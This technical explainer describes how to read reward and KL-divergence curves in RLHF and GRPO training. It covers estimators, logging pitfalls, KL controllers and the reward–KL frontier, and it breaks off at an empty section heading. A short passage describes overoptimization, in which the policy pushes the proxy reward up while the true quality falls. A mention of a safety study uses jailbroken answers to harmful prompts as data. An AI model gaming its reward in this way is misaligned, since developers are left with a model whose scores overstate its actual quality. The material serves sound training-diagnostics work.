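# KL divergence and reward scores as signs of trouble during reinforcement learning from feedback

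## What do the reward and KL curves record during training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments of its own output. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring system gives each response a number, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers apply it after pretraining, and usually after a round of supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used two million responses per training run in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper on the method. That is too many to read, so engineers watch averages. Two of the most watched are the reward score and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from a frozen reference copy.

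In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, written π. Given a prompt x, it assigns each possible response y a probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (the words and word fragments that the model emits one at a time). The frozen model is called the reference policy, written ρ here. Nathan Lambert notes in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Two runs with the same KL divergence may therefore have quite different reference models.

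The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the policy π and the reference model ρ is the average of log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] over responses sampled from the policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. At 5 nats, a typical response from the policy is about 150 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. The total over a response is the sequence KL, and dividing it by the number of tokens gives the per-token KL.

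The scores can come from a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers a prompt with four continuations and asked them to pick the best. They then fitted a function r(x, y) so that the quantity

e^r(x, chosen) / [e^r(x, y₀) + e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂) + e^r(x, y₃)]

came out as high as possible across the labelled examples. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves this fraction unchanged. The labels fix differences between responses to the same prompt and nothing else, so the level of the score is arbitrary before training of the policy even begins.

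A program can also supply the score. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from his course on post-training, describes this as the same loop with a verification function in place of the reward model. The example script in *GRPO Trainer*, a manual page for Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL, trains a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with a function that rewards accurate answers. Either way, training maximises a proxy reward, which stands in for the quality that the developers want. A more trusted measure of that quality, such as fresh human judgment, is called a gold reward and is not part of the training loop.

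### One training step

Lambert's *Lecture 4* describes the loop for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm Ziegler and colleagues used. One step runs as follows.

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts and the policy samples a response to each.
2. The reward model takes in the prompt and the response and returns one score for the whole response.
3. The reference policy computes the log-probability that it would have given each token of the same response. The trainer subtracts this from the policy's own log-probability, token by token.
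4. The trainer multiplies each difference by the KL coefficient β and subtracts the result from the reward at that token. The score itself enters at the last token.
5. From these rewards the trainer computes an advantage for each token, roughly how much better things turned out than another network, the value function, had predicted.
6. An update to the weights makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable. The trainer usually passes over the same batch two to six times, with a clipping rule that limits the change, and then samples afresh.

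Many recent runs instead use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has no value function. The policy samples a group of responses to each prompt, and the advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Any KL penalty goes into the loss function at step 6, not into the reward. This difference affects what a curve labelled "reward" contains.

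### The penalised reward

Steps 2 to 4 implement a formula from Ziegler and colleagues:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

The second term, averaged over the policy's samples, is β times the KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues give it several purposes. It acts as an entropy bonus, which discourages the policy from concentrating its probability on a few responses. It also keeps the policy within the range where r is valid, since the reward model was trained on text sampled from ρ and its scores for very different text are extrapolations. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition. Labelers judged only the style of a continuation, so keeping it coherent and on topic depended on staying close to ρ.

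For monitoring, the most important purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. The higher the KL divergence, the less evidence there is that the reward scores are accurate. Ziegler and colleagues also addressed this problem by collecting new labels on the policy's current output and retraining the reward model during training. Labelers preferred the resulting policy's summaries of Reddit posts to those of a policy trained without fresh labels 71% of the time.

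Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of OpenAI's 2019 code, works through the penalty on a three-token response. The reference log-probabilities are −3.3213, −4.9980 and −3.8690. After an update, the policy's might be −3.6528, −5.0406 and −3.2339. Subtracting the reference values from the policy's gives −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351, which sum to 0.261. A single response can give a negative sum; only the average over many samples estimates the KL divergence. With a score of 0.4 and a β of 0.15, the starting value in OpenAI's style tasks, the penalty is about 0.039 and the penalised reward about 0.361. The Hugging Face write-up adds the β term where the formula subtracts it, which in a real trainer would reward the policy for moving away from the reference.

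β can be a constant. Ziegler and colleagues found, however, that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β, by at most 2% per update, upward when the KL was above target and downward when it was below. In a run of this kind the KL curve sits near its target by design. An objective that pulls hard against the reference would show up in a climbing β, and an engineer who watches only the KL would miss it.

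### Which number is on the dashboard?

The loop produces several quantities with confusingly similar names. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* defines those that TRL logs. The trainer's code follows *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, in which Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's later summarisation pipeline from scratch and listed more than 20 details that the pipeline depends on. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.trainer.verl.utils* uses a second naming scheme, adapting the metrics of the popular training library verl.

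| Quantity | Name in TRL's PPO code | Name in Trinity | Point in the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, r | `objective/scores` | `critic/score/mean` | After scoring (2) |
| KL divergence from the reference | `objective/kl` | | After the reference pass (3) |
| KL penalty, β × KL | `objective/non_score_reward` | | During reward shaping (4) |
| Penalised reward, R | `objective/rlhf_reward` | `critic/rewards/mean` | After reward shaping (4) |
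| Advantage | | `critic/advantages/mean` | Before the update (5) |
| KL between successive policies | `policy/approxkl_avg` | | During the update (6) |

The raw score and the penalised reward can move in opposite directions. For example, if β is 0.05 and the score rises from 1.0 to 2.0 while the KL divergence rises from 5 to 30 nats, the penalised reward falls from 0.75 to 0.5. An engineer could correctly report either that reward had doubled or that it had dropped by a third, depending on which curve they meant. Hugging Face's advice that the reward "should keep going up" refers to the penalised reward. The reward logged in GRPO excludes the KL penalty, so it measures a different quantity from `objective/rlhf_reward` in a PPO run, which includes the penalty.

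Even the raw score may have been adjusted. OpenAI's 2019 code replaced the reward model's score with −1 if a continuation had no full stop between tokens 16 and 24. TRL has an option that subtracts a constant from the scores of responses without an end marker. Part of an early rise in the score can therefore come from the policy learning to stop in the right place. If 30% of responses initially score −1 and the rest average zero, the mean rises by 0.3 when those responses end correctly and also average zero, even if the writing is otherwise unchanged.

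Someone searching a dashboard for "KL" can mistake the quantity in the last row of the table for the KL divergence from the reference. It compares the policy with itself a moment earlier, and it is tiny in a stable run. In Hugging Face's reconstruction, it was about 0.0004 over the first two epochs with OpenAI's original optimiser and about 0.0024 with PyTorch's version of the same optimiser. The KL divergence from the reference reached 17.5 in one run of the larger model with the PyTorch version. Names can also confuse the penalty with the divergence. NVIDIA's NeMo RL library exports the value that its algorithms log as `kl_penalty` under the name `rl.kl.divergence`. A reader cannot tell from the name alone whether the number has already been multiplied by β, which would make it 20 times smaller at a β of 0.05.

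Some training runs have no KL curve. TRL's GRPO code sets β, the weight of the KL penalty, to zero by default and logs the KL divergence only when β is nonzero. Lambert reports in his tenth lecture that several 2026 training recipes drop the penalty, and that those for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 to K3 models have no reference policy either. The divergence can still be measured without being penalised, and Lambert shows a run of the open model OLMo-2-7B that recorded it throughout with β at zero.

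### Why the level of the reward says little

The comparison labels don't determine the level of r, so engineers set it by convention. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the reference policy. Their code samples these responses, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores, and then replaces every score r with (r − μ)/σ. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so apart from adjustments like the −1 rule, its curve starts near zero whatever the quality of the text. A later value of 1.5 means that the reward model scores the average response 1.5 standard deviations above the average reference response. The later responses could be excellent, or they could be mediocre and the reference responses very poor.

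Retraining the reward model during a run also changes how the score is measured. In their runs with fresh labels, Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model once before PPO began and 19 more times during the run, each time starting with a new random final layer. The score curve for such a run therefore combines scores from 20 versions of the reward model, and a jump in the curve may reflect a switch between versions.

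A reward score means little on its own. In the sample log on Hugging Face's PPO page, a summary of a post about unwanted feelings for a friend scores 3.92, and a summary of a post about revenge by loud music scores 6.84. We can't tell from these scores whether either summary is good without knowing the spread of scores on reference responses. The higher-scoring summary may not even be the better one, because the two answer different prompts and the comparison labels didn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

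GRPO discards the absolute level of the rewards at every step. Rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 within a group yield advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1, and so do rewards of 100, 100, 101 and 101. If all four responses earn the same reward, the group contributes no gradient "regardless of absolute reward", according to verl-omni's *Training Metrics*. PPO trainers do something similar across a batch. For example, verl's code rescales, or "whitens", the advantages after computing them. Their mean is then close to zero whether or not the run is going well, so it can help catch coding errors but doesn't measure progress.

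Pass/fail rewards are an exception, at least before this rescaling. If a checker returns 1 for an answer it judges correct and 0 otherwise, an average reward of 0.6 means that 60% of the sampled answers passed. The average doesn't show whether the checker was right to pass them.

### What engineers expect to see

In a healthy run, the mean reward climbs steadily while the KL divergence grows slowly from zero. Response length should stay stable or rise slightly, and the entropy of the policy (the spread of its choices) should decline slowly. In his fourth lecture, Lambert gives illustrative ranges for the KL: a rise to between 2 and 5 is normal, a value above 10 suggests an explosion, and one stuck at zero suggests that the policy is not learning. He says a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. These thresholds vary with the task, the model and the algorithm; Ziegler and colleagues,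 for example, aimed for 8 nats in one set of experiments. In the OLMo run without a penalty, the reward climbed over about a million responses while the KL rose and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert also calls healthy.

The reward r is the trainer's only information about quality. Normalisation removes the level and scale of r but keeps its ranking of responses, so a faulty ranking still affects the update. The reward may be inverted (its sign reversed), as happened in one of OpenAI's GPT-2 runs in 2019, or corrupted (wrong for some responses) by noise or a stray component. How the fault appears in the curves, if it appears at all, depends on where in the chain it occurs and whether the logging code reads the reward before or after that point.

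A rising reward doesn't establish that the responses are improving, even when the code is correct. Training can push the proxy reward up while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimization. When Hugging Face tried OpenAI's summarisation task with the 2019 code, the reward went up, but the team had difficulty reproducing the behaviour that Ziegler and colleagues had reported, in which the policy copied whole sentences while skipping irrelevant preamble. The team concluded from the sample outputs that the policy had overfitted. To validate its current PPO trainer, Hugging Face used a judge that was not used in training, GPT-4o mini, which preferred the trained policy's summaries 64.7% of the time, against 33.0% for the supervised model it started from.

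## How is per-token KL computed, and when does the number mislead?

A KL curve is an estimate, computed from the tokens that the policy happened to sample. The exact KL divergence is an average over every possible response. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are more than 10^112 possible continuations of 24 tokens, the length that Ziegler and colleagues used in their style tasks, and no trainer can sum over them. At a single token position, though, the sum has only 50,257 terms. If h is the prompt plus the response so far, and v runs over the vocabulary, the exact KL at the next position is

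KL(h) = Σ_v π(v|h) log[π(v|h) / ρ(v|h)]

The sequence KL is the expected sum of the per-token KLs along a response (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*). A trainer can therefore estimate it by sampling a response from the policy, computing the exact KL at each position and adding up the results, as *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) recommends. The extra arithmetic is modest because the policy already computes its full next-token distribution in order to sample. However, the method needs the full distribution from both models at every position, and most trainers keep only each model's log-probability for the sampled token and estimate the KL from those two numbers.

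### Three estimates from one sampled token

Write r for ρ(v|h)/π(v|h), the reference's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a short blog post that most later work on the subject cites, compared three estimators:

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = (r − 1) − log r

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence. k2 squares the log-ratio, so it can't be negative. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Under the policy's own samples r averages exactly 1, so the addition leaves the mean unchanged. It also makes every value zero or positive, because log r never exceeds r − 1.

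Take an invented vocabulary of three tokens:

| Sampled token | π | ρ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.223 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.288 | 0.041 | 0.046 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.0253 | 0.0249 | 0.0253 |

The exact KL is 0.0253 nats. k1 and k3 are unbiased estimates of it, and k2 is slightly low on average. The estimators differ far more in spread. A single draw of k1 has a standard deviation of 0.22, about nine times the exact KL, compared with 0.016 for k3.

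Schulman found the same pattern with two normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3. A standard error of 10% of the true value would therefore require about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. The bias of k2 was 0.2%. At a true KL of 0.5, the bias of k2 grew to 25%, and k1 was no longer much noisier than the others (its standard deviation was 2 times the true value, against 1.7 times for k3). Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator" than k2.

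k3 can do much worse than k1 when the policy has nearly abandoned something that the reference still produces often. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and the reference gives each 0.5. The exact KL is 0.69. For the common token k3 is 0.19, and for the rare one it is 493. About nine batches in ten, at 100 draws each, contain no rare token, and in those k3 reads 0.19. If the rare token turns up once, k3 reads 5.1. k1 reads 0.69 in the first case and 0.62 in the second.

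Amini and colleagues encountered this problem when they fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The plain log-ratio averaged 6.76 nats per response with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3, applied to whole responses, averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The problem came from negative reviews, which the original model wrote readily and the tuned model almost never did. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low mean to numerical instability. Trainers usually apply k3 token by token, where the ratios are less extreme, but the arithmetic above shows that a single token position can still cause the problem.

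Their own method, which uses the exact KL at each position, also averaged 6.76 and cut the standard deviation to 0.11. They claimed to prove that its variance never exceeds that of k1. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) reproduced the improvement but showed by counterexample that the guarantee is false. Two responses are enough to show this, each with probability ½ under the policy and ¼ under the reference. The log-ratio of the whole response is then always log 2, so k1 has no variance. But if the reference gives their first tokens probabilities ¾ and ¼, the exact per-position KLs sum to 1.24 for the first response and 0.14 for the second. The exact method removes the noise at each position, but in k1 the noise at one position sometimes cancels the noise at another. The exact method is still a reasonable recommendation in practice.

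Rounding also matters when the two models are nearly identical, as they are at the start of a run. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, showed that subtracting two separately rounded log-probabilities can turn a real difference into zero, and that k3 can come out as zero even when the log-ratio is accurate. The examples use 32-bit numbers and differences near 10⁻⁸, which are too small to see on a chart, but the effect grows at lower precision. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, numbers between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart, so if a pipeline stores log-probabilities in that format, a change of less than 0.008 in a log-probability of −3 can vanish. A KL of exactly zero in the first few steps is therefore weak evidence that the policy hasn't moved.

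### When does a negative KL point to a bug?

The true KL is never negative, but k1 is negative for every sampled token that the reference rates as more probable than the policy does. This happens on 30% of draws in the three-token example. The average over 100 such tokens would fall below zero about one time in eight. The standard error over 100,000 tokens, treated as independent, is 0.0007, so an average of −0.01 isn't due to chance.

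There is a simple identity behind the diagnosis. Suppose the scored tokens actually came from some distribution μ, which may or may not be the policy. The average of k1 is then

E_μ[log(π/ρ)] = KL(μ‖ρ) − KL(μ‖π)

where KL(μ‖ρ) means the KL divergence of μ from ρ, averaged over samples from μ. If μ is the policy, the last term is zero and the average is the KL that the engineer wanted. If the average stays below zero over many tokens, then the text came from something closer to the reference than to the policy as the trainer scores it, or else the code computes one of the log-probabilities wrongly.

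Sampling settings are a likely source of error in the KL estimate. Suppose the policy assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three tokens, and the reference assigns 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. The exact KL is 0.021. If the generation code always picks the most probable token while the trainer scores with the unmodified probabilities, k1 equals log(0.5/0.6), or −0.18, every time. Sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens the distribution, also pushes the estimate down here. The error can also be positive. In the table above, always picking token A would give 0.223, nine times the true KL. Ziegler and colleagues avoided the mismatch by dividing the original model's logits (the scores from which it computes probabilities) by the temperature before training, so that sampling and scoring used the same distribution throughout.

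Masking errors add tokens that the policy never wrote to the per-token KL average, such as prompt tokens, padding after the end of a response or, when training agents, text returned by a tool. If training has made the policy worse than the reference at predicting these tokens, their log-ratio averages below zero, and a long prompt can outweigh a short response.

Subtracting the log-probabilities in the wrong order flips the sign of the whole KL curve. If an indexing error shifts the policy's log-probabilities by one position, they refer to tokens that the policy didn't sample there, most of them very improbable, and k1 becomes strongly negative. The same shift in the reference's log-probabilities makes k1 strongly positive, which an engineer could mistake for a policy that has drifted far from the reference.

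k3 conceals nearly all of this. PyTorch's manual page for its own version, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, warns that on tokens from any other source the result stays nonnegative but "no longer estimates either KL divergence". In the example with the most probable token, where k1 reads −0.18, k3 reads 0.018. That is close to the true 0.021, so nothing looks wrong. It costs almost nothing to log k1 alongside k3, and the sign of k1 is a free test of the pipeline.

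### Why can a correct measurement be a bad loss term?

A trainer can also use the estimate as a penalty, but an estimator that is correct on average may then push the policy in the wrong direction or not at all.

The KL depends on the policy twice: through the log-ratio, and through which tokens the policy samples. If k is an unbiased estimator, the gradient of the KL with respect to the model's weights has two parts to match:

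∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π]

When a trainer puts k in the loss function, automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed and computes only the first part. When a trainer subtracts k from the reward, as in the PPO recipe, the update contains only the second part.

The gradient of k1 is ∇log π, which averages to zero over the policy's samples because the average is Σ_v ∇π(v|h), the gradient of a sum that always equals 1. Adding k1 to the loss therefore only adds noise and doesn't pull the policy toward the reference model, however large β is. Putting k1 in the reward instead gives the full, correct gradient of the KL penalty.

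k3 in the loss produces the gradient of KL(ρ‖π), with the two models swapped. Tang and Munos show how accidental this is. Multiply the r − 1 term in k3 by any constant λ, and the estimator still has the right average. The strength of the penalty, however, scales with λ, and at λ = 0 it disappears. k2 has a biased value, yet differentiating it gives exactly the right gradient at a single token position. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and Amos derive the same results, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the two by reporting the value of k3 while using the gradient of k2.

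| Estimator | As a measurement | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Unbiased, noisy at low KL | No average effect | Correct gradient |
| k2 | Biased as KL grows | Correct gradient at one position | Biased gradient |
| k3 | Unbiased, with rare huge values | Gradient of KL(ρ‖π) | Biased gradient |

Even a correct gradient at each position is only part of the gradient of the sequence KL, because it ignores how a token affects later positions. Subtracting k1 from the reward and crediting each token with the penalties that follow it accounts for that effect.

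Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four of these combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. With k1 in the loss, several runs became unstable, and the stable ones performed much like runs with no penalty. With k3 in the reward, every run collapsed partly or completely. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. For Qwen at a β of 0.05, k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss, with average relative improvements of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

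The choice between k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss probably matters more the further the policy is from the reference model. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a β of 0.001, the k3 loss and the correct gradient reached similar rewards at similar KL. The two directions of the KL are nearly equal when the models are close. When they tried to pull an 8-billion-parameter model towards a 70-billion-parameter one, which starts far away, the correct gradient reduced the KL but the k3 loss made little progress. Tang and Munos call the k3 loss, which GRPO popularised, a bug rather than a design choice. The results of Shah and colleagues support them on performance, though training with k3 in the loss remained stable. By contrast, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that a run with k1 in the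 loss learned at first and then collapsed, while k2 stayed stable, but it studies diffusion models, which generate text by a different process.

A nonzero β and an accurate KL curve therefore don't establish that anything is keeping the policy close to the reference model. Using k1 in the loss produces both without constraining the policy. A pair of short runs can test this. If increasing β tenfold doesn't change the KL, the penalty isn't working.

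### Per token or per response?

A per-token KL of 0.02 nats over a 400-token response gives a sequence KL of 8 nats. If the responses grow to 800 tokens and the per-token KL stays at 0.02, the sequence KL doubles to 16 nats. The typical next-token choice hasn't changed, but the policy makes twice as many of them. On a training plot, the sequence KL would look like rapid drift while the per-token KL stayed flat.

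Total KL is hard to compare across runs whose responses differ in length. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the 8-nat target applied to 24-token continuations, so it allowed about 0.33 nats per token. Over 400 tokens, the same target would allow only 0.02 nats per token, a much smaller change at each step. An alarm threshold is therefore hard to reuse in another project if it omits the response length.

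There are also two ways to average KL per token. Suppose a batch has one response of 100 tokens with a KL of 10 nats and another of 900 tokens with a KL of 9 nats. Averaging within each response and then across responses gives (0.10 + 0.01)/2, or 0.055. Dividing the total KL by the total number of tokens gives 19/1,000, or 0.019. If a training library switches methods between versions, the reported KL could change by a factor of about three even if the policy hasn't changed.

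### A few tokens can carry most of the change

Two policies can have the same average per-token KL of 0.02 nats over 400 tokens but differ from the reference in different places. One might differ by 0.02 nats at every position, while the other differs by 1.5 nats at each of the first five positions and by a total of 0.5 nats over the remaining 395. Both would have the same value on the KL curve, though the second policy may open its answers in an entirely different way from the reference.

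Safety training seems to produce changes of the second kind. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They paired each of 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, then computed the KL between each chat model and its base at each position of the answer. The KL was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. The chat models would rarely have written these answers themselves, so these values aren't the KL divergence on a policy's own samples that a training dashboard shows.

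The first few tokens can greatly change a model's behaviour, because the rest of the response depends on them. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its responses to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks also barely changes the model's token probabilities at most positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models before and after such training and found almost no divergence at more than 83% of token positions under DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty, and at more than 98% under another recipe, SimpleRL. *Rebellious Student* (2026) found that a GRPO-trained policy also stays close to its base model at most positions. Both papers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,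 a symmetric relative of KL that can't exceed log 2 (0.69 nats), so their values show that the changes are sparse but can't be converted into nats of KL.

Safety training can spread the divergence beyond the start of a response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the safety training of current models as shallow, with the divergence concentrated in the opening tokens, but its own method spreads it over a passage in which the model assesses the request, with a peak near the decision to answer or refuse. In *SAVeR²* (2026), a model trained to reason about safety had a high KL from its base model throughout its responses to safety prompts and a low KL on general prompts. A dashboard that averages over both kinds of prompt would hide this difference, just as it hides behaviours that occur in only a few responses.

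Per-token KL also depends on response length. If an opening phrase accounts for 7.5 nats and the rest of the response for almost nothing, the per-token KL is 0.19 in a 40-token response and 0.019 in a 400-token one. If the policy then learns to write longer responses, its per-token KL will fall even though it hasn't moved back towards the reference. Plotting the KL by position, or the 99th percentile over positions next to the mean, shows this concentration using values the trainer already has.

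### When a controller holds the KL in place

The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used in some runs adjusts β after each update in two steps:

e = clip[(KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2]

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 e)

The first line computes the relative error and clips it to between −0.2 and 0.2. The second multiplies it by a gain of 0.1, so each update changes β by at most 2%. With a target of 8 nats and a measured KL of 12, the relative error is 0.5. The controller clips it to 0.2 and raises β by 2%, the same increase it would make for a KL of 80.

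These small steps compound, so if the KL stays well above target, β doubles in 35 updates and grows tenfold in about 116. A style run had roughly 1,950 batches, which is enough time for β to change by many orders of magnitude and hold the KL near its target even if the reward steadily pushes it up. But β can rise by at most 49% in 20 updates, which is too slow to hide a sudden jump. The jump appears in the KL curve before β has adjusted much.

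Errors in the measured KL also affect training, because the controller uses it to adjust β. If one of the bugs described earlier keeps the measured KL negative, the relative error is clipped to −0.2 at every update, and β falls to 13% of its starting value after 100 updates. The penalty then barely constrains the policy, and the logged KL may still be too low to show how far the policy has moved.

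### Runs without a penalty, and references that move

The KL penalty remains standard in training on human preferences. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it the most popular form of regularisation in most implementations as of 2026. Many developers have dropped it in training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answers. *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods* (Hu, 2025) sets DAPO and similar methods apart because they omit the penalty.

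KL is easier to interpret when it is logged but not penalised. No term in the objective pulls it down, so it measures how far the reward and optimiser have moved the policy. It can still be small. The DAPO policy in *Sparse but Critical* was trained without a penalty and stayed close to its starting point at most positions. A penalty can still help keep training stable. Shah and colleagues also trained models asynchronously, with one set of machines generating responses while another updated the weights, so the responses came from slightly outdated policies. In this setting, runs with no KL term became unstable, while runs with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss did not.

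Some developers keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves between resets, but not over the whole run. Shah and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty.

The KL drops to zero each time the reference is reset to the current policy, and adding up the peaks between resets doesn't give the total distance from the original. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the KL is half the squared distance between their means, so moving the mean by 1 gives 0.5 nats. If the reference then resets and the mean moves by another 1 in the same direction, the chart shows 0.5 nats again, but the KL from the original is 2 nats. If the second move is in the opposite direction, the chart looks the same, but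 the KL from the original is 0. A run with resets can therefore show only modest peaks while the policy ends up far from where it began. Engineers can detect this by keeping the original checkpoint and measuring KL against it as well, even if the penalty uses the newer one.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Large training runs usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Even with the same weights, the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because they round differently or because the generating program uses compressed weights. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed runs, lists this mismatch among the practical problems that standard textbooks don't cover. When outputs change after a speed-up, Verma first checks the KL between the accelerated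 sampler and one that runs in ordinary 16-bit precision.

The KL from the sampler to the model being trained compares two versions of what should be the same policy, so ideally it is close to zero. It doesn't measure how far training has moved the model from the reference. In asynchronous training it also includes the effect of outdated weights. Some methods penalise this KL directly. Amos cites StableReinforce, which applies k1 or k3 to it. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) compares ways to estimate a KL of this kind, since storing the sampler's full next-token distribution for every generated token takes a lot of space. The options that take less space store a few extra sampled tokens, or only the most probable ones.

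The mismatch also distorts the ordinary KL curve, as the identity given earlier shows. If μ is the sampler, π the policy as the trainer computes it, and ρ the reference, the average of k1 is KL(μ‖ρ) − KL(μ‖π). Suppose the sampler is 0.020 nats per token from the reference and 0.005 from the trainer's version of the policy. The curve then shows 0.015. If the mismatch grows to 0.015 while the sampler's distance from the reference stays the same, the curve falls to 0.005. The growing mismatch causes this drop, but it looks as if the policy is returning to the reference. Reweighting each sample by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's corrects the average, but over long responses these ratios vary so widely that the corrected estimate can be very noisy.

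## How should reward and KL move together in a sound run?

Reward and KL normally rise together, because a policy can't score higher than the reference policy without moving away from it. For a given reward function and reference policy, each level of KL has a highest average reward that any policy can reach, whatever algorithm trains it. An engineer can compare a run with this limit, called the reward–KL frontier. The comparison uses sequence KL, so an engineer who logs per-token KL must first convert it to a total.

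### The best policy for a given penalty

Leaving out the prompt for brevity, training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖ρ)

Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = β E_π[log(ρ(y) e^{r(y)/β} / π(y))]

The expression ρ(y) e^{r(y)/β} isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

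π*(y) = ρ(y) e^{r(y)/β} / Z

Substituting this into the previous line gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL in the second is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly β KL(π‖π*). *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof. The result is much older than language models. Physicists call π* a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to papers from 2005 and 2007.

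The formula reweights the reference policy's responses, which is called exponential tilting. Take two responses that the reference produces equally often, with rewards of 0 and 1. At a β of 0.5, their weights are 1 and e² (about 7.4), so the optimal policy picks the better response 88% of the time. At a β of 0.1, it does so more than 99.99% of the time. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the policy, because the constant cancels out in the division by Z.

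### Why the slope of the frontier equals β

Every π* lies on the frontier. If another policy had the same KL and more reward, it would have a higher J, which is impossible. Varying β therefore traces out the whole curve. To find its slope, write t for 1/β and Λ(t) for log Z. The mean reward R and the KL divergence K of the optimal policy are then

R(t) = Λ′(t)

K(t) = t R(t) − Λ(t)

Differentiating the second line gives K′ = R + tR′ − Λ′, which equals tR′ because Λ′ = R. The slope of reward against KL is therefore R′/K′ = 1/t = β. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) reaches the same value by treating the KL as a fixed budget and calculating the reward gained per unit of KL when that budget increases slightly.

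The result holds because each additional nat of KL adds β to the penalty. If that nat raised reward by more than β, moving further would improve the objective, and if it raised reward by less, the policy would already have moved too far. A smaller β lets the policy move further, to a flatter part of the curve. The frontier therefore flattens as KL grows, with each nat adding less reward than the one before.

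Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved a related identity. At the optimum, the gain in reward over the reference policy is

gain = β [KL(π*‖ρ) + KL(ρ‖π*)]

The second divergence is positive, so the reward gain divided by the KL always exceeds β at the optimum. A ratio below β is a warning sign that can be checked without estimating the frontier. It means the KL penalty is larger than the reward gain, so the policy scores worse on its own training objective than the reference does.

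### A worked case with normally distributed scores

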